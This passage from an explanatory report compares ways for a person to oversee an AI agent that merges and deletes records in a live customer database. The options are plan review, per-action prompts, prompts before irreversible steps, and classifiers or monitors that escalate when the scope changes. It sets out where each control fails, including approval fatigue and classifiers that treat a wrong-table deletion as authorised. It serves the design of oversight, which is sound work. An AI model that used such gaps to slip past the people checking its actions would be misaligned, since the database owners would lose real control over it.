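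| Plan review and prompts for irreversible actions | Flaws missed in the plan; mistakes between the two prompts; errors missed at a prompt | About 3 minutes | Evidence covers the parts, not the combination |
| Plan review, automatic checks and a return to the user when the scope changes | Flaws missed in the plan; harm the classifier misses; changes of scope that nobody recognises | About 2 minutes, plus any interruptions | Evidence covers the parts, not the combination |

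Reviewing only the plan takes little effort, but the agent can still fail after the user approves a good plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, about a third of runs with a perfect plan failed. Relying on plan review alone is easier to justify if the agent works on a disposable copy and the user checks the result before using it.

Prompts for every action take the most attention and may protect the company least. By the time the deletion comes up, the employee may have answered dozens of harmless requests, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands at that stage. Real users probably click faster than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, whose only task was reviewing, so they would spend less time but might catch even less.

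Under the third arrangement, the employee sees only two prompts and may read them more carefully. The higher detection rate early in sessions suggests this, but no experiment has tested a run with so few prompts. The prompts can also contain more than the command. Before the deletion, the software could show the merging rule, the number of records in each database and a sample of merged customers, giving the employee a second chance to notice the married couple. *Guarded Commits (2026)* describes a way to enforce such an approval at the point where a change takes effect. Its experiments show that this is feasible, but they don't show that it works better than other approval systems.

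Someone also has to list the irreversible actions. Sending the customer table to an outside address is as hard to undo as deleting it, so that should require a prompt too. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Codex instead lets actions run freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, and asks the user only when the agent needs to go outside it. With this approach, no one has to foresee each dangerous command, but the sandbox offers little protection if the live database is inside it.

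*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes something close to the fourth arrangement, in which routine work proceeds within declared limits and the software can call in a person when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. Nobody knows how often the employee would be interrupted. If a language model decides what counts as a change of scope, it may miss important choices or raise many false alarms, as the monitors tested by Sun and colleagues did. Interrupting the employee only when the agent requests an extra permission would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't reveal a change to the rule for duplicates.

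With the expected-loss model's invented figures, the loss is 29.6 with plan review only and 36.6 with a prompt for every action, at the late-session detection rate. It falls to 26.9 with plan review and a prompt before the deletion, and to 12.2 with plan review and a classifier that stops 89% of wrong deletions. The 89% may be too optimistic, because the plan calls for a deletion and the classifier may treat a command that deletes from the wrong table as authorised. If it stopped only 14% of wrong deletions, it would do no better than the prompt before the deletion.

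For a live database, the employee could combine the last two arrangements. They would read a short plan, leave routine actions to the classifier, and personally approve the deletion and the switch to the new database. This takes about a minute more than the fourth arrangement. Anthropic's testers added almost nothing to the classifier, but the employee knows the customers and can recognise a couple whose records were wrongly merged, which neither the classifier nor a hired tester would notice.
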